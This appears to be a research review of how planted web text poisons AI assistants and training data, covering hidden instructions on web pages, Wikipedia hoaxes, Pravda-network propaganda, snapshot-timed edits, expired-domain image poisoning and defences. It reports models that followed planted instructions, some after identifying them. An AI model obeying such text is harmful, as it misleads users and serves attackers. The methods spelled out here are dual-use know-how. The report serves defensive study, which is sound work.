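READMEs and instruction files go through review, but visitors have to trust the people who control that review. One project's lead developer added a hidden instruction to its README for language models to buy a digital token. A signature on that change would have proved only who approved it. Someone who downloads an unfamiliar project and opens it with an agent also has to trust the repository's owner, who may be the attacker.

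Package documentation, documentation services and skill collections also lie outside the review process of the projects that use them. There is little evidence on them. Ye and colleagues built their collection from public datasets rather than poisoning a live documentation service. Zhu and colleagues collected skills from GitHub but used them, unpoisoned, as part of the user's setup.

A developer reviewing an assistant's code is more likely to notice a strange package than a missing security check, because the package's name appears in the code. A list of approved packages would block most lookalike packages automatically. Ye and colleagues worry that such lists would entrench the few packages that models already favour. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete a line of code that imports a machine-learning package, it chose the same package every time.

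## Who plants text for AI systems on the open web, and does it work?

Nakibly and Babo found only 43 hidden attacks in 142.7 million items on GitHub. The wider web contains many more instructions addressed to AI systems, but site owners wrote most of them, often to keep AI systems away. Khodayari and colleagues counted such instructions mainly in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of web pages every month. They searched about half of its October 2025 edition for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. That portion covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They added about 3,300 matches from Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet.

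Many matches were harmless, since tutorials and news stories about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers checked all 31,206 matches, using software that grouped similar cases, and confirmed 15,387 as real instructions to AI systems. Common Crawl alone had 12,075 of them on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

### Instructions addressed to machines

The table shows what the 15,387 instructions were for. One instruction can have several purposes.

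| Purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restrict the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear further aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

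Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as an attack, though a site owner might call it self-defence. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to return random numbers. This spoils the page for programs that collect text in bulk, without affecting human visitors. The promotional instructions are closer to the poisoning that misleads an assistant's users. Some praise a product, 502 call for a positive review, and 542, from only two hosts, tell the model to cite a particular page.

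Site operators themselves had placed 80.6 percent of the instructions found in Common Crawl. More than half of these were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Another 17.6 percent came from people who supply a site's listings, such as employers advertising jobs. User comments, where outsiders can plant text, accounted for only 220 instructions, or 1.8 percent.

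That percentage makes the practice look rarer than it is, because one operator can put the same instruction on thousands of pages. Counted by host, the comments appeared on 81 of the 285 affected hosts, or 28 percent. Common Crawl also skips sites that require a login or block crawlers, which leaves out most social media.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models obey such instructions, using 100 different ones and the pages that contained them. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 trials. Small open models followed the planted instruction in 8 percent of trials on plain text and 4.2 percent overall. Closed commercial models followed it in 0.6 percent of trials overall, or five out of 800, and pointed out the attack in 25.1 percent. In six of the 5,200 trials, the model identified the planted instruction and obeyed it anyway.

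Models obeyed less often when they received a page's full code, partly because they sometimes failed to answer. When the input was the server's complete response, 25.8 percent of trials ended in an error, mainly because the text was too long for the model. The rates were also low because most of the instructions were fixed, generic commands. A determined attacker could write instructions better suited to a particular assistant, and an assistant that can send messages or spend money could do more harm than one that only writes summaries.

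### Old instructions and removed ones

To study how long instructions stay on web pages, Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier Internet Archive copies of the pages that contained an instruction in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93.1 percent already contained an instruction. The figure was 77.3 percent at six months and 65.8 percent at 12 months.

These figures measure the age of the instructions still present, not the share that survive. Suppose 100 pages each contain an instruction one October, and their owners remove it from 90 of them within a year. If five new pages have acquired one by then, a researcher will find 15 instructions. Ten of them, or 67 percent, will be at least a year old, although only 10 percent of the original 100 survived. The sample would also not include anything that an attacker planted and a moderator removed between two crawls.

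A later check of the 4,608 instructions in the text elements of pages is a better guide to removal. By January 2026, 1,583 of them, about a third, were no longer there. In some cases a job advert had expired or a form had changed. A few sites may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different page, although the researchers also reopened pages in an ordinary browser window and checked by hand. Neither set of figures is specific to user comments, which moderators may remove sooner than site owners remove their own text.

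Google's security staff searched several editions of Common Crawl in a similar way, using Gemini to judge the purpose of each match before people reviewed the results. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes pranks, requests to add context to AI summaries, promotion and attempts to drive AI agents away. One site tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. The few attempts at theft or destruction were unsophisticated and mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The staff saw little sign of attackers using the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

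Google reported that malicious cases of planted text rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could amount to a handful of pages or to thousands. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as AI agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites and thought this pointed to organised tooling. Neither they nor Google found a sophisticated coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95 percent of all instructions, but no evidence of coordination. People copying a phrase from a blog post would produce much the same pattern.

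### A card-game champion and a hot-dog contest

These searches covered only phrases addressed to machines, so they could not have found a planted false claim about, for example, who won a championship. The evidence on false content therefore comes from people who planted a claim themselves and from audits of what chatbots repeat.

Stoner took about 20 minutes to plant the invented card-game championship that several chatbots repeated. The paragraph stayed on Wikipedia from early 2025 until Stoner published an account of the experiment in 2026. It then disappeared within minutes, evidently because the account drew editors' attention to it.

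In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a South Dakota championship that does not exist. According to Germain's account, quoted in *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not treat the ranking as real. The chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, but after Germain added a line saying that it was not satire, they seemed for a while to treat it as more credible.

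Despite the title of Schneier's post, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through live search, because a company can't retrain a model on a new web page overnight.

The claim kept appearing after it was exposed as a hoax. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that ranked her first, but the chatbot she tried to fool still named Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain suggests that the BBC story and several blog posts had made his page more prominent, even though the BBC story called the claim false. Publicity could also lead a chatbot to correct its answer. A comment under Schneier's post quotes a reply from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, that calls Germain's article deliberately fake and mentions the press coverage.

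Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers by hula-hooping skill. When the host searched for it during the Scientific American interview, Google's AI Overview described the made-up officers as real.

### Questions with few sources

These experiments succeeded on questions that hardly anyone else had written about. Stoner chose the card-game title for that reason, estimating that the internet had perhaps ten meaningful sources on it. If the planted pages are the only ones on a subject, the model has no other pages to base its answer on. On a question with thousands of good answers online, a planted page has to outrank most of them to be read at all, and the model will probably read it alongside pages that disagree.

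Researchers who study search engines use the term "data void" for a topic on which reputable information is scarce and poor sources dominate the results. An attacker can create one by inventing an event and naming it. The South Dakota hot-dog championship, for example, never took place, so no newspaper has reported on it, and no fact-checker will debunk a claim that few people have heard.

Simon Willison, a software developer, gave another example in SEJeff's forum thread about the card-game experiment, *I won a championship that doesn't exist*. In September 2024, Willison named a whale in a Californian harbour "Teresa T" in a blog entry and a video caption. By his account, chatbots with web search gave that as its name for a few weeks, though there was probably no other name for them to find.

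An attacker gains little from most questions about whales' names or card-game titles, because few people ask them. But many practical questions, such as which local lawyer to hire or whether a small company's product is any good, also have few good sources. Germain advises people to be most careful with AI answers about products, local businesses and recent news.

According to *The correction runs on a different clock*, a post on onyxdigital's personal blog, DuckDuckGo's AI answers told users in June 2026 that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The tool had reportedly combined a Reddit hoax, an invented local news site and a genuine report of a rabies death in Ohio. If this account is right, an AI tool can repeat a false claim about even a well-covered subject when the claim is newer than everything that contradicts it.

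### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites based in Moscow. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, concluded that the network publishes its articles more to influence AI systems than to persuade readers directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Some researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming". In NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers.

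*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study from October 2025, found much less repetition. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each one four times in each country. Only 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 34 answers (8 percent) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the citation to support the claim, and about a third of the rest presented the site as one side of conflicting reports.

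Almost all the citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's highly specific questions produced 14, and questions the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories produced 20. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the network because nothing better is available, and that flooding the web has not changed their answers in general. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

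The 5 percent figure comes from only 13 questions, so it depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose. The two explanations are also more compatible than the study's title suggests. If a network invents an event, the invention itself creates the data void. The void explains how the planted page gets into the answer, but it doesn't rule out that someone planted the page to be found. The study is good evidence against the stronger claim that the network has changed what chatbots tell people about widely reported events.

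The most recent audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), used only questions about stories that appear on Kremlin-aligned sites but have little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70 percent of its 128 answers about such claims, and Mistral Large did so in 71 percent.

These percentages include answers that repeated a claim in order to question it. Among the answers that repeated one, Claude presented it as true in 28 percent and Mistral in 48 percent. As a share of all the answers about contested claims, that is

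Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

A reader who asked about one of these stories would therefore have been told, between a fifth and a third of the time, that it was true. Repeating a question could change the answer. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken a particular Ukrainian village, and Mistral's replies ranged from saying there was no evidence to confirming the capture.

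GDI also tried removing 191 known sites from Claude's search results. The number of matched answers in which those sites appeared fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure, but this suggests that the claims also reach the model through other pages. The Decoder describes a similar earlier case, in which Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

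Chatbots did much better on stories that had received more attention. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with NewsGuard that used 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely to leave a false story entirely unchallenged than ordinary search results, which many people would use instead.

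The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's usually failed to. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions. That is a fair point about how many users see these answers, but the products still give them when somebody asks.

The British think tank Demos tested how five companies' AI models responded to claims from a single source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The late head of the Wagner mercenary force founded this self-described human rights group, which the EU and the United States have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6 percent of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without telling the user about the sanctioned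 source, and 52 percent rejected the claims in some way.

Some of these models were small or old. OpenAI replied that the study used a model it has since retired and never offered in ChatGPT. Newer products aren't always better, though. NewsGuard found that Claude gave false information in only three of 45 answers about Pravda claims in May 2025 but did worse in 2026.

The audits differ mainly in their questions and their definitions of repetition. More fundamentally, it is hard to blame the network for its share of false answers, because chatbots may handle its stories much as they handle other false news. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false news claims of all kinds more than 28 percent of the time, not far below the 33 percent in the Pravda audit.

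Models can affirm a false story for reasons unrelated to planted text. After fake videos showed two rock musicians criticising Armenia's prime minister, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister. The chatbots said yes in 11 of 24 answers. One of Claude's answers named a different musician, and the fact-checkers found no such criticism by that person either. The model may have invented this example instead of taking it from a planted page.

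Planted text can also reach AI systems through training, but the evidence for this route is thinner. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Many developers train models on text from Common Crawl, a web archive. DFRLab could not test whether models had absorbed the pages, because the large open model it used was trained on text only up to December 2023.

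In tests of older propaganda, the model completed an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, but reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. An archived page may therefore never affect a model, perhaps because developers filter and deduplicate text before training.

### Selling places in AI answers

Companies have a simpler motive than governments because a chatbot's recommendation can bring in customers. An industry called generative engine optimisation, or GEO, now helps them appear in AI answers, much as search engine optimisation helps them rank in search results. Some of this work is harmless, such as writing a clearer product page, but Hannah Perry of Demos told Nilsson-Julien that it also includes editing existing material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

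Companies also publish blog posts that rank themselves first. In the interview with Scientific American, Germain mentioned a study in which ChatGPT cited such a post in about 44 percent of its answers to questions about the best product of some kind. Shoppers would probably discount such a ranking on the company's own site, but in a chatbot's answer it can look like independent advice. Germain also found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on sponsored financial advice.

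A company can pose as a satisfied customer on a forum, which it can't easily do on its own blog. In June 2026, Reddit moderators complained to 404 Media about peptide sellers. Moderators see the posts they remove, so their reports are good evidence that sellers are trying this. They can't see how many posts they miss or what chatbots do with them. The WARP simulation suggests that a comment that stays online and appears in search results could often get chatbots to name a product.

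Reddit and Google have only partly addressed the manipulation of AI answers. Matt Southern, a writer at Search Engine Journal, says that Reddit has long fought coordinated manipulation and that Google adds context labels to some Reddit material in its AI Overviews. Even with these measures, AI systems still tend to return to the same few pages. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that after Germain's experiment, Google named attempts to manipulate AI answers in its spam policy, but described this as a clarification of existing rules.

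Carl Miller, who co-founded a research centre at Demos, told Nilsson-Julien that GEO companies are quickly developing methods that hostile states could easily use, though he was not accusing the companies of working for any state. A method that gets a supplement into a chatbot's answer could also get a false story about a war into one.

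## How long does planted text last, how far does it reach and what does it cost?

What a company or a government gains by planting text depends on how many answers the text affects before somebody removes it. A rough estimate multiplies four quantities:

affected answers = questions per day × exposure rate × conditional mention rate × days retrievable

The first quantity is the number of questions people ask AI systems about the topic each day. The two rates, which also appear in the WARP experiment, are how often a system receives the planted text and how often it then repeats the claim. The last quantity is the number of days on which a search or an index can still return the text, which may differ a lot from how long the text stays on the page.

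Suppose, for illustration, that people ask 1,000 questions a day and that the two rates are 0.6 and 0.5, close to WARP's results for Co-STORM with one altered page. The text then affects 300 answers a day, which is 12.5 answers if it stays retrievable for an hour, 2,100 for a week and 109,500 for a year.

The rates vary widely by topic. With the rates from the test on unapproved supplements, 0.215 and 0.465, the same 1,000 questions give about 100 affected answers a day. On general questions about weight-loss supplements, the agents never received the planted text, so it would have affected no answers even after a year. The factors are also not independent, because a topic that draws more questions probably has more pages competing for the same few places, which lowers exposure.

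Different defences work on different factors:

| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| Questions per day | Assistants that decline a topic or send users to an official source |
| Exposure rate | Leaving editable sites out of searches, restricting who can edit a page, holding back recent edits |
| Conditional mention rate | Filtering retrieved text, comparing it with other sources, models that doubt unfamiliar names |
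| Days retrievable | Faster review by editors and moderators, more frequent re-indexing, shorter caching |

Some of these defences need information about the edit itself. Wikimedia Enterprise, the commercial service of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, sends its customers signals about edit quality, page protection and breaking news. An assistant could use these signals to hold back a doubtful change.

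Halving any one factor halves the number of affected answers. The two rates can't exceed 1, but planted text can last an hour or a year, which is 8,760 times as long. How long the text lasts therefore accounts for much of the difference between a harmless edit and a serious one.

### How soon editors catch false text

The best evidence on how long planted text lasts and how far it reaches comes from Wikipedia, which keeps a public history of every page. In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) identified 2.1 million incidents of damage on the English site between September 2002 and October 2006. They estimated how many times people viewed each damaged page before someone repaired it. Editors repaired 42 percent of the incidents within one view, but 11 percent lasted more than 100 views, 0.75 percent more than 1,000, and 0.06 percent,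 or 1,260 incidents, more than 10,000.

Only a minority of this damage resembled poisoning. In a sample of 308 incidents, 20 percent contained misinformation, while 53 percent contained nonsense and 28 percent offensive text, both of which a reader can usually recognise. Priedhorsky and colleagues considered misinformation essentially impossible to detect automatically, and visitors often miss it because they have come to learn about the subject. The repair figures cover all kinds of damage together, so they probably understate how long misinformation lasted.

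In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied whole articles about things that do not exist, a kind of damage closer to poisoning. They found 21,218 such hoaxes that editors had flagged and deleted. Experienced editors check new articles, usually within an hour of their creation, and 90 percent of the hoaxes were flagged within an hour of that check. Detection then slowed, reaching 92 percent after a day and 96 percent after a month, and one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50 percent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 percent chance of lasting at least another year.

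A few long-lived hoaxes can affect more answers than all the rest combined, so the typical repair time is a poor guide to total reach. At the illustrative rate of 300 answers a day for each hoax, 90 hoaxes that each last an hour would affect 1,125 answers in total, while a single hoax that lasts a year would affect 109,500.

In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, the Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) gives more recent figures, counting 467 million reverted edits across all of Wikimedia's wikis. Editors or bots reverted 55 percent of them within 48 hours and 13 percent after more than a year. The count includes any edit after which the page returned to exactly its earlier text, whether or not the edit did any harm, so it doesn't show that 13 percent of vandalism lasts more than a year. On 30 dictionary wikis, most of them small, more than 95 percent of reverts came in a later calendar month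 than the edit, which looks more like routine maintenance than a failure to catch vandals.

All three sets of figures leave out false text that nobody has caught. Kumar and colleagues also left out false sentences in otherwise accurate articles, because Wikipedia has no way to tag a single fact as false. Stoner's paragraph about the card-game championship was this kind of falsehood.

### Ten years of invented history

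The author known as Zhemao kept up a much larger hoax on the Chinese Wikipedia. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that she began inventing Chinese history in 2010 and turned to Russian history in 2012. She created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more, writing several million words. Many described a war over a great silver mine at Kashin, a real Russian town that never had such a mine. She ran at least four accounts that lent one another credibility.

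A novelist called Yifan exposed the hoax in June 2022 after looking for ideas in the article about the mine. Yifan noticed that the Russian Wikipedia had shorter articles on these events or none at all. A footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century.

Anyone who checked that footnote could have found the problem, but few people did. The invented articles supported one another, so a reader who moved from one to the next would have found apparent confirmation. A retrieval system that compares several passages could be misled in the same way if one author wrote them all. However, Zhemao is an extreme case and was apparently not trying to influence AI systems. Her story shows how long false text can last on a major wiki, but not how often this happens.

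### Forum comments and AI-written edits

There seem to be no comparable survival figures for forums. Moderators can remove a comment within minutes, but a comment that nobody removes may stay up for years. Zhang and colleagues recall that Google's AI Overviews once recommended putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. Nobody had planted the joke for an AI system to find, but a planted comment could last just as long.

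Moderation can also change quickly once a community knows it is a target. One supplement forum changed its practices after the first publicity about WARP, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much sooner its moderators then removed planted comments.

It is also unclear whether AI-written edits last longer than human ones, but results from Kumar and colleagues give some reason to expect that they do. Successful hoaxes were, on average, nearly twice as long as legitimate articles. People shown a hoax beside a real article and asked to pick the hoax by reading alone were right only 66 percent of the time, partly because they trusted well-formatted text. A language model can produce long, well-formatted text very cheaply.

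But a program the researchers trained for the same task was right 86 percent of the time. It also used the creator's earlier edits and how often other articles mentioned the subject. Better writing changes neither, so this kind of check may still catch AI-written hoaxes that fool readers.

### Popular pages and neglected ones

A page that many people read attracts attackers, because they gain more from each day that planted text survives there. It also attracts reviewers, but not always enough. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed a Wikipedia article and how often anyone edited it. The article "Message" was popular, but people edited it only once every 19 days on average. In early 2006, someone deleted all its text, and nobody restored it for 35 hours, during which people viewed the empty page about 120,000 times.

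Even quick repairs can't fully protect a page under constant attack. In October 2006, readers of the article "Wiki" saw a damaged version in about 330,000 of 3.1 million views. Editors repaired most of the damage within minutes or hours, but attackers kept damaging the page again. For such a page, the number of days in the reach estimate has to include the time each repeated edit stayed up.

Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes with more daily views tended to be caught sooner, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and the hoaxes that lasted longest collected the most views overall. They rejected the hypothesis that readers catch a hoax after a roughly constant number of views, which would make total reach the same for popular and obscure pages. Most hoaxes were obscure, with a median of three views a day among those that survived at least a week, but 24 drew more than 10,000 views each.

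Pages that few people watch favour an attacker because a change is less likely to be noticed. AI assistants may make this worse, because people who read a claim in an assistant's answer often never open the source page. The claim then reaches more readers without more people checking the page. A page with few human visitors could still supply many answers, so view counts alone would be a poor way to decide which pages need watching.

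### Copies that outlive a correction

When an editor corrects a page, the false text can remain in copies that the editor doesn't control.

| Copy | What it takes to remove the text |
|---|---|
| Search index or cached page | The search engine or tool has to fetch the corrected page, or the copy has to expire |
| Chunks and embeddings in a knowledge base | The operator has to index the document again and delete the old entries |
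| Mirror site or translation | The people who run or edit it have to make the same correction |
| Data dump or offline copy | Each user has to replace the file with a later one |
| An assistant's saved memory | The user or developer has to find and delete the entry |
| Training set | The developer has to remove the text and, if a model has learned from it, retrain or otherwise correct the model |

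In the ConfusedPilot tests, the false sales claims disappeared about a minute after the researchers deleted the file, because Microsoft ran both the file store and the index. No single organisation controls every copy of a public wiki. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* lists monthly dumps of every public Wikimedia wiki, mirror sites that host them, copies of its search indexes and files for reading offline. Wikimedia Enterprise calls a May 2026 dataset a photograph of Wikipedia at a single moment, so a company that builds a knowledge base from it in December will be using text from May.

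Wikimedia's newer export files come with checksums, short codes that change if the file changes. Users can check a download against them with a standard program, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). This detects a damaged file, but not a false article that was already on the wiki when Wikimedia made the file.

Before anyone exposed Zhemao's hoaxes, editors had translated one of her articles for the English, Arabic and Russian Wikipedias. Sixth Tone reported that when the Chinese Wikipedia announced that most of the hoax articles were gone, it warned that false information might have reached other platforms.

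### Slow crawlers

A delay in crawling can protect users from planted text or prolong its effect. Suppose that the text stays on a page for L days and that a crawler visits every T days, where L is shorter than T. If the attacker doesn't know when the crawler will come, the chance that it picks up the text is L/T. If it does, the index keeps the text until the next visit, T days later. The average time in the index is therefore

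(L / T) × T = L

A slower crawler leaves the average unchanged but makes the outcome more uneven. If an editor removes planted text after an hour and the crawler visits once a day, the crawler misses the text in 23 cases out of 24 and no answers change. In the remaining case, the text stays in the index for a full day and, at the illustrative rate, affects 300 answers. The average is 12.5 answers, the same as if the assistant had read the live page.

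Real crawlers visit at less regular intervals, and a site can sometimes ask for an earlier visit. An attacker who can predict the visit is a bigger exception, because text planted for only the hour around it could stay in the index for a full day every time.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's data dumps would copy a given article. AI developers often train on these dumps because Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site in bulk. At the time, Wikimedia took a snapshot of the English Wikipedia twice a month. Each snapshot took almost a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about 30 minutes. A false sentence on the page at that moment would stay in that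 snapshot even if an editor removed it from the live page soon afterwards.

An attacker would need to edit an article shortly before the snapshot copies it, because an earlier edit might be reverted first. Carlini and colleagues found that about 32 percent of reverts between January 2021 and June 2022 came more than an hour after the edit. Using these times and cautious assumptions about the errors in their predictions of when articles would be copied, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into the snapshot for 6.5 percent of articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller wikis take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

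The researchers made no edits, and their estimate ignores the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone who tried to poison a fifteenth of Wikipedia. But it also allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a single page could try again at the next snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could snapshot articles in random order, so that an attacker would not know how long planted text had to survive. If the snapshots were spread over 24 hours and vandalism took an average of 2.5 hours to detect, this would protect about 89.5 percent of articles. Or Wikimedia could hold each snapshot for a while and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors would catch 90 percent of bad edits if they had a day for review, up from 50 percent with five minutes. Both fixes would work less well on pages with few active editors.

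Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a January 2026 decision to stop the mid-month snapshots and publish a new kind of export. The Foundation builds the new files from a table of current page versions that it updates daily. The published predictions relied on the old process, so they probably don't apply directly to these files. But the old process still produces a widely used file of current articles, and in early 2026 Wikimedia had no plan to drop it.

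Wikimedia recommended the new files because they are more stable. The recorded decision includes neither random ordering nor a holding period. Monthly snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities each year, but a bad snapshot now remains the latest one for longer.

### What attackers and defenders spend

Stoner spent about $12 and 20 minutes on the false championship. Carlini and colleagues found similarly low prices for another attack, on large collections of training images. Many of these collections list the images' web addresses instead of storing the images. If a website's domain registration lapses, someone else can buy the domain and serve different images from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each collection for $60 a year or less.

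That can be enough to affect a model. In a simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in a collection of about 400 million. The addresses of those 1,000 images were for sale for a total of $1,000. A model trained on the altered collection misidentified the targeted image 60 percent of the time. The simulation tested training, so the same sum might achieve more or less against a retrieval system.

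Planted text costs little to write because a small language model can produce it, as one did for WARP. Accounts are free on most wikis and forums, but established accounts take time to build. Kumar and colleagues found that most legitimate new articles came from editors with a long record, while hoaxers tended to register just before creating the hoax.

Reviewers have to examine every edit to find the few bad ones. Priedhorsky and colleagues assumed 280,000 edits a day and 30 seconds to review each one, which would occupy 28,000 volunteers for five minutes a day each. By xcollazo's count, the English Wikipedia received 174,012 revisions on 15 March 2026. Reviewing them all at the same rate would take 1,450 hours. Programs can do much of this work, but 30 seconds is too short for a person to check whether a footnote supports a claim.

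Scanning the web for planted text also requires human judgement. When reviewers checked the matches that Khodayari and colleagues had collected, about half were not real instructions. After a page is corrected, each company that holds a copy must re-index it, so the total work grows with the number of copies, while the attacker only has to make the edit once.

### Why attacks may not pay

A cheap attack can still lose money, because each affected answer may be worth very little. If one affected answer in 1,000 leads to a sale with a profit of $20, each answer is worth 2 cents on average. At the illustrative rate, the attacker earns 25 cents if the planted text stays retrievable for an hour, $42 for a week and $2,190 for a year. An attacker who spends $12 and 20 minutes would lose money whenever editors removed the text within an hour. Fast review can therefore discourage attacks even though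 some get through.

This calculation applies to a seller of cheap products. A fraudster who can take a victim's savings earns far more from one success, and a government may pay to spread a story without expecting any sales.

Attackers also risk losing their earlier work. After Yifan's discovery, the Chinese Wikipedia banned all four of Zhemao's known accounts, deleted most of the invented articles and reverted her changes to others. Editing many pages affects more answers, but if the edits come from the same accounts, one suspicious edit can lead reviewers to the rest. Separate accounts reduce this risk but take more time to build.

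Carlini and colleagues provide the best evidence that a cheap attack can go unused. They searched two of the image collections for addresses that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found one, which its new owner was using to show advertisements. The weakness had existed for years, but they found no sign that anyone had used it to poison a model. The search covered only two collections and dates from 2023, before selling places in AI answers became an industry.

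## Can an AI system detect or outvote planted text?

An assistant may read planted text before an editor or moderator removes it, so developers also look for defences within the assistant. They can exclude risky sources, try to detect planted passages, or combine passages so that no single one determines the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested some of the simpler options against WARP, the attack that steers research agents with one short addition to a forum page.

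### Blocking and filtering forum text

The researchers blocked Co-STORM from retrieving anything from eight platforms where the public posts, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia. They compared its reports on the 176 test questions with and without the block. They did not rerun the attack, but the block would have kept out all their planted text, because every page they had altered was on one of those platforms.

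Blocking pages had little measured effect on the reports. A grading model scored them from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26. Co-STORM did not run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, so it used 10.2 sources per question instead of 12.5. A measure of how much the sources differed from one another fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

Zhang and colleagues still conclude that blocking makes the reports worse. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the underlying model writes, and that the diversity measure misses some of what makes informal, first-hand accounts distinctive. This is plausible, since someone cancelling an Xfinity contract may learn more from a customer who did it last month than from the company's help page. But the experiment did not measure how much useful information is lost when such accounts are blocked.

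A blocklist also covers only the sites on it. This one would have kept out Stoner's Wikipedia paragraph about the card-game championship, but not the website Stoner registered to support it. It would have missed Germain's hot-dog ranking too.

A more selective defence is to have a language model judge each passage before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would add 7 to 11 percent to the number of model calls if only the public posts were screened, and 33 to 61 percent if every source were, but they did not test how much planted text it would catch. A small purpose-built classifier would use less computation, but nobody has the labelled examples needed to train one, and it might discard genuine comments that happen to recommend a brand.

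Perplexity filters are cheaper still. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the text's n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Some attacks use a program to search for wording that ranks highly, which can produce garbled text with high perplexity. Filtering out such text works against those attacks. But a language model wrote WARP's planted sentences, and they were more fluent than people's forum posts.

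The researchers tested three detectors of this kind on 300 snippets containing planted text and 300 clean ones of the same length. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random planted snippet as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors scored between 0.615 and 0.675, but only when more fluent text was counted as more suspicious. Such filters normally treat less fluent text as suspicious, so they would tend to throw out genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

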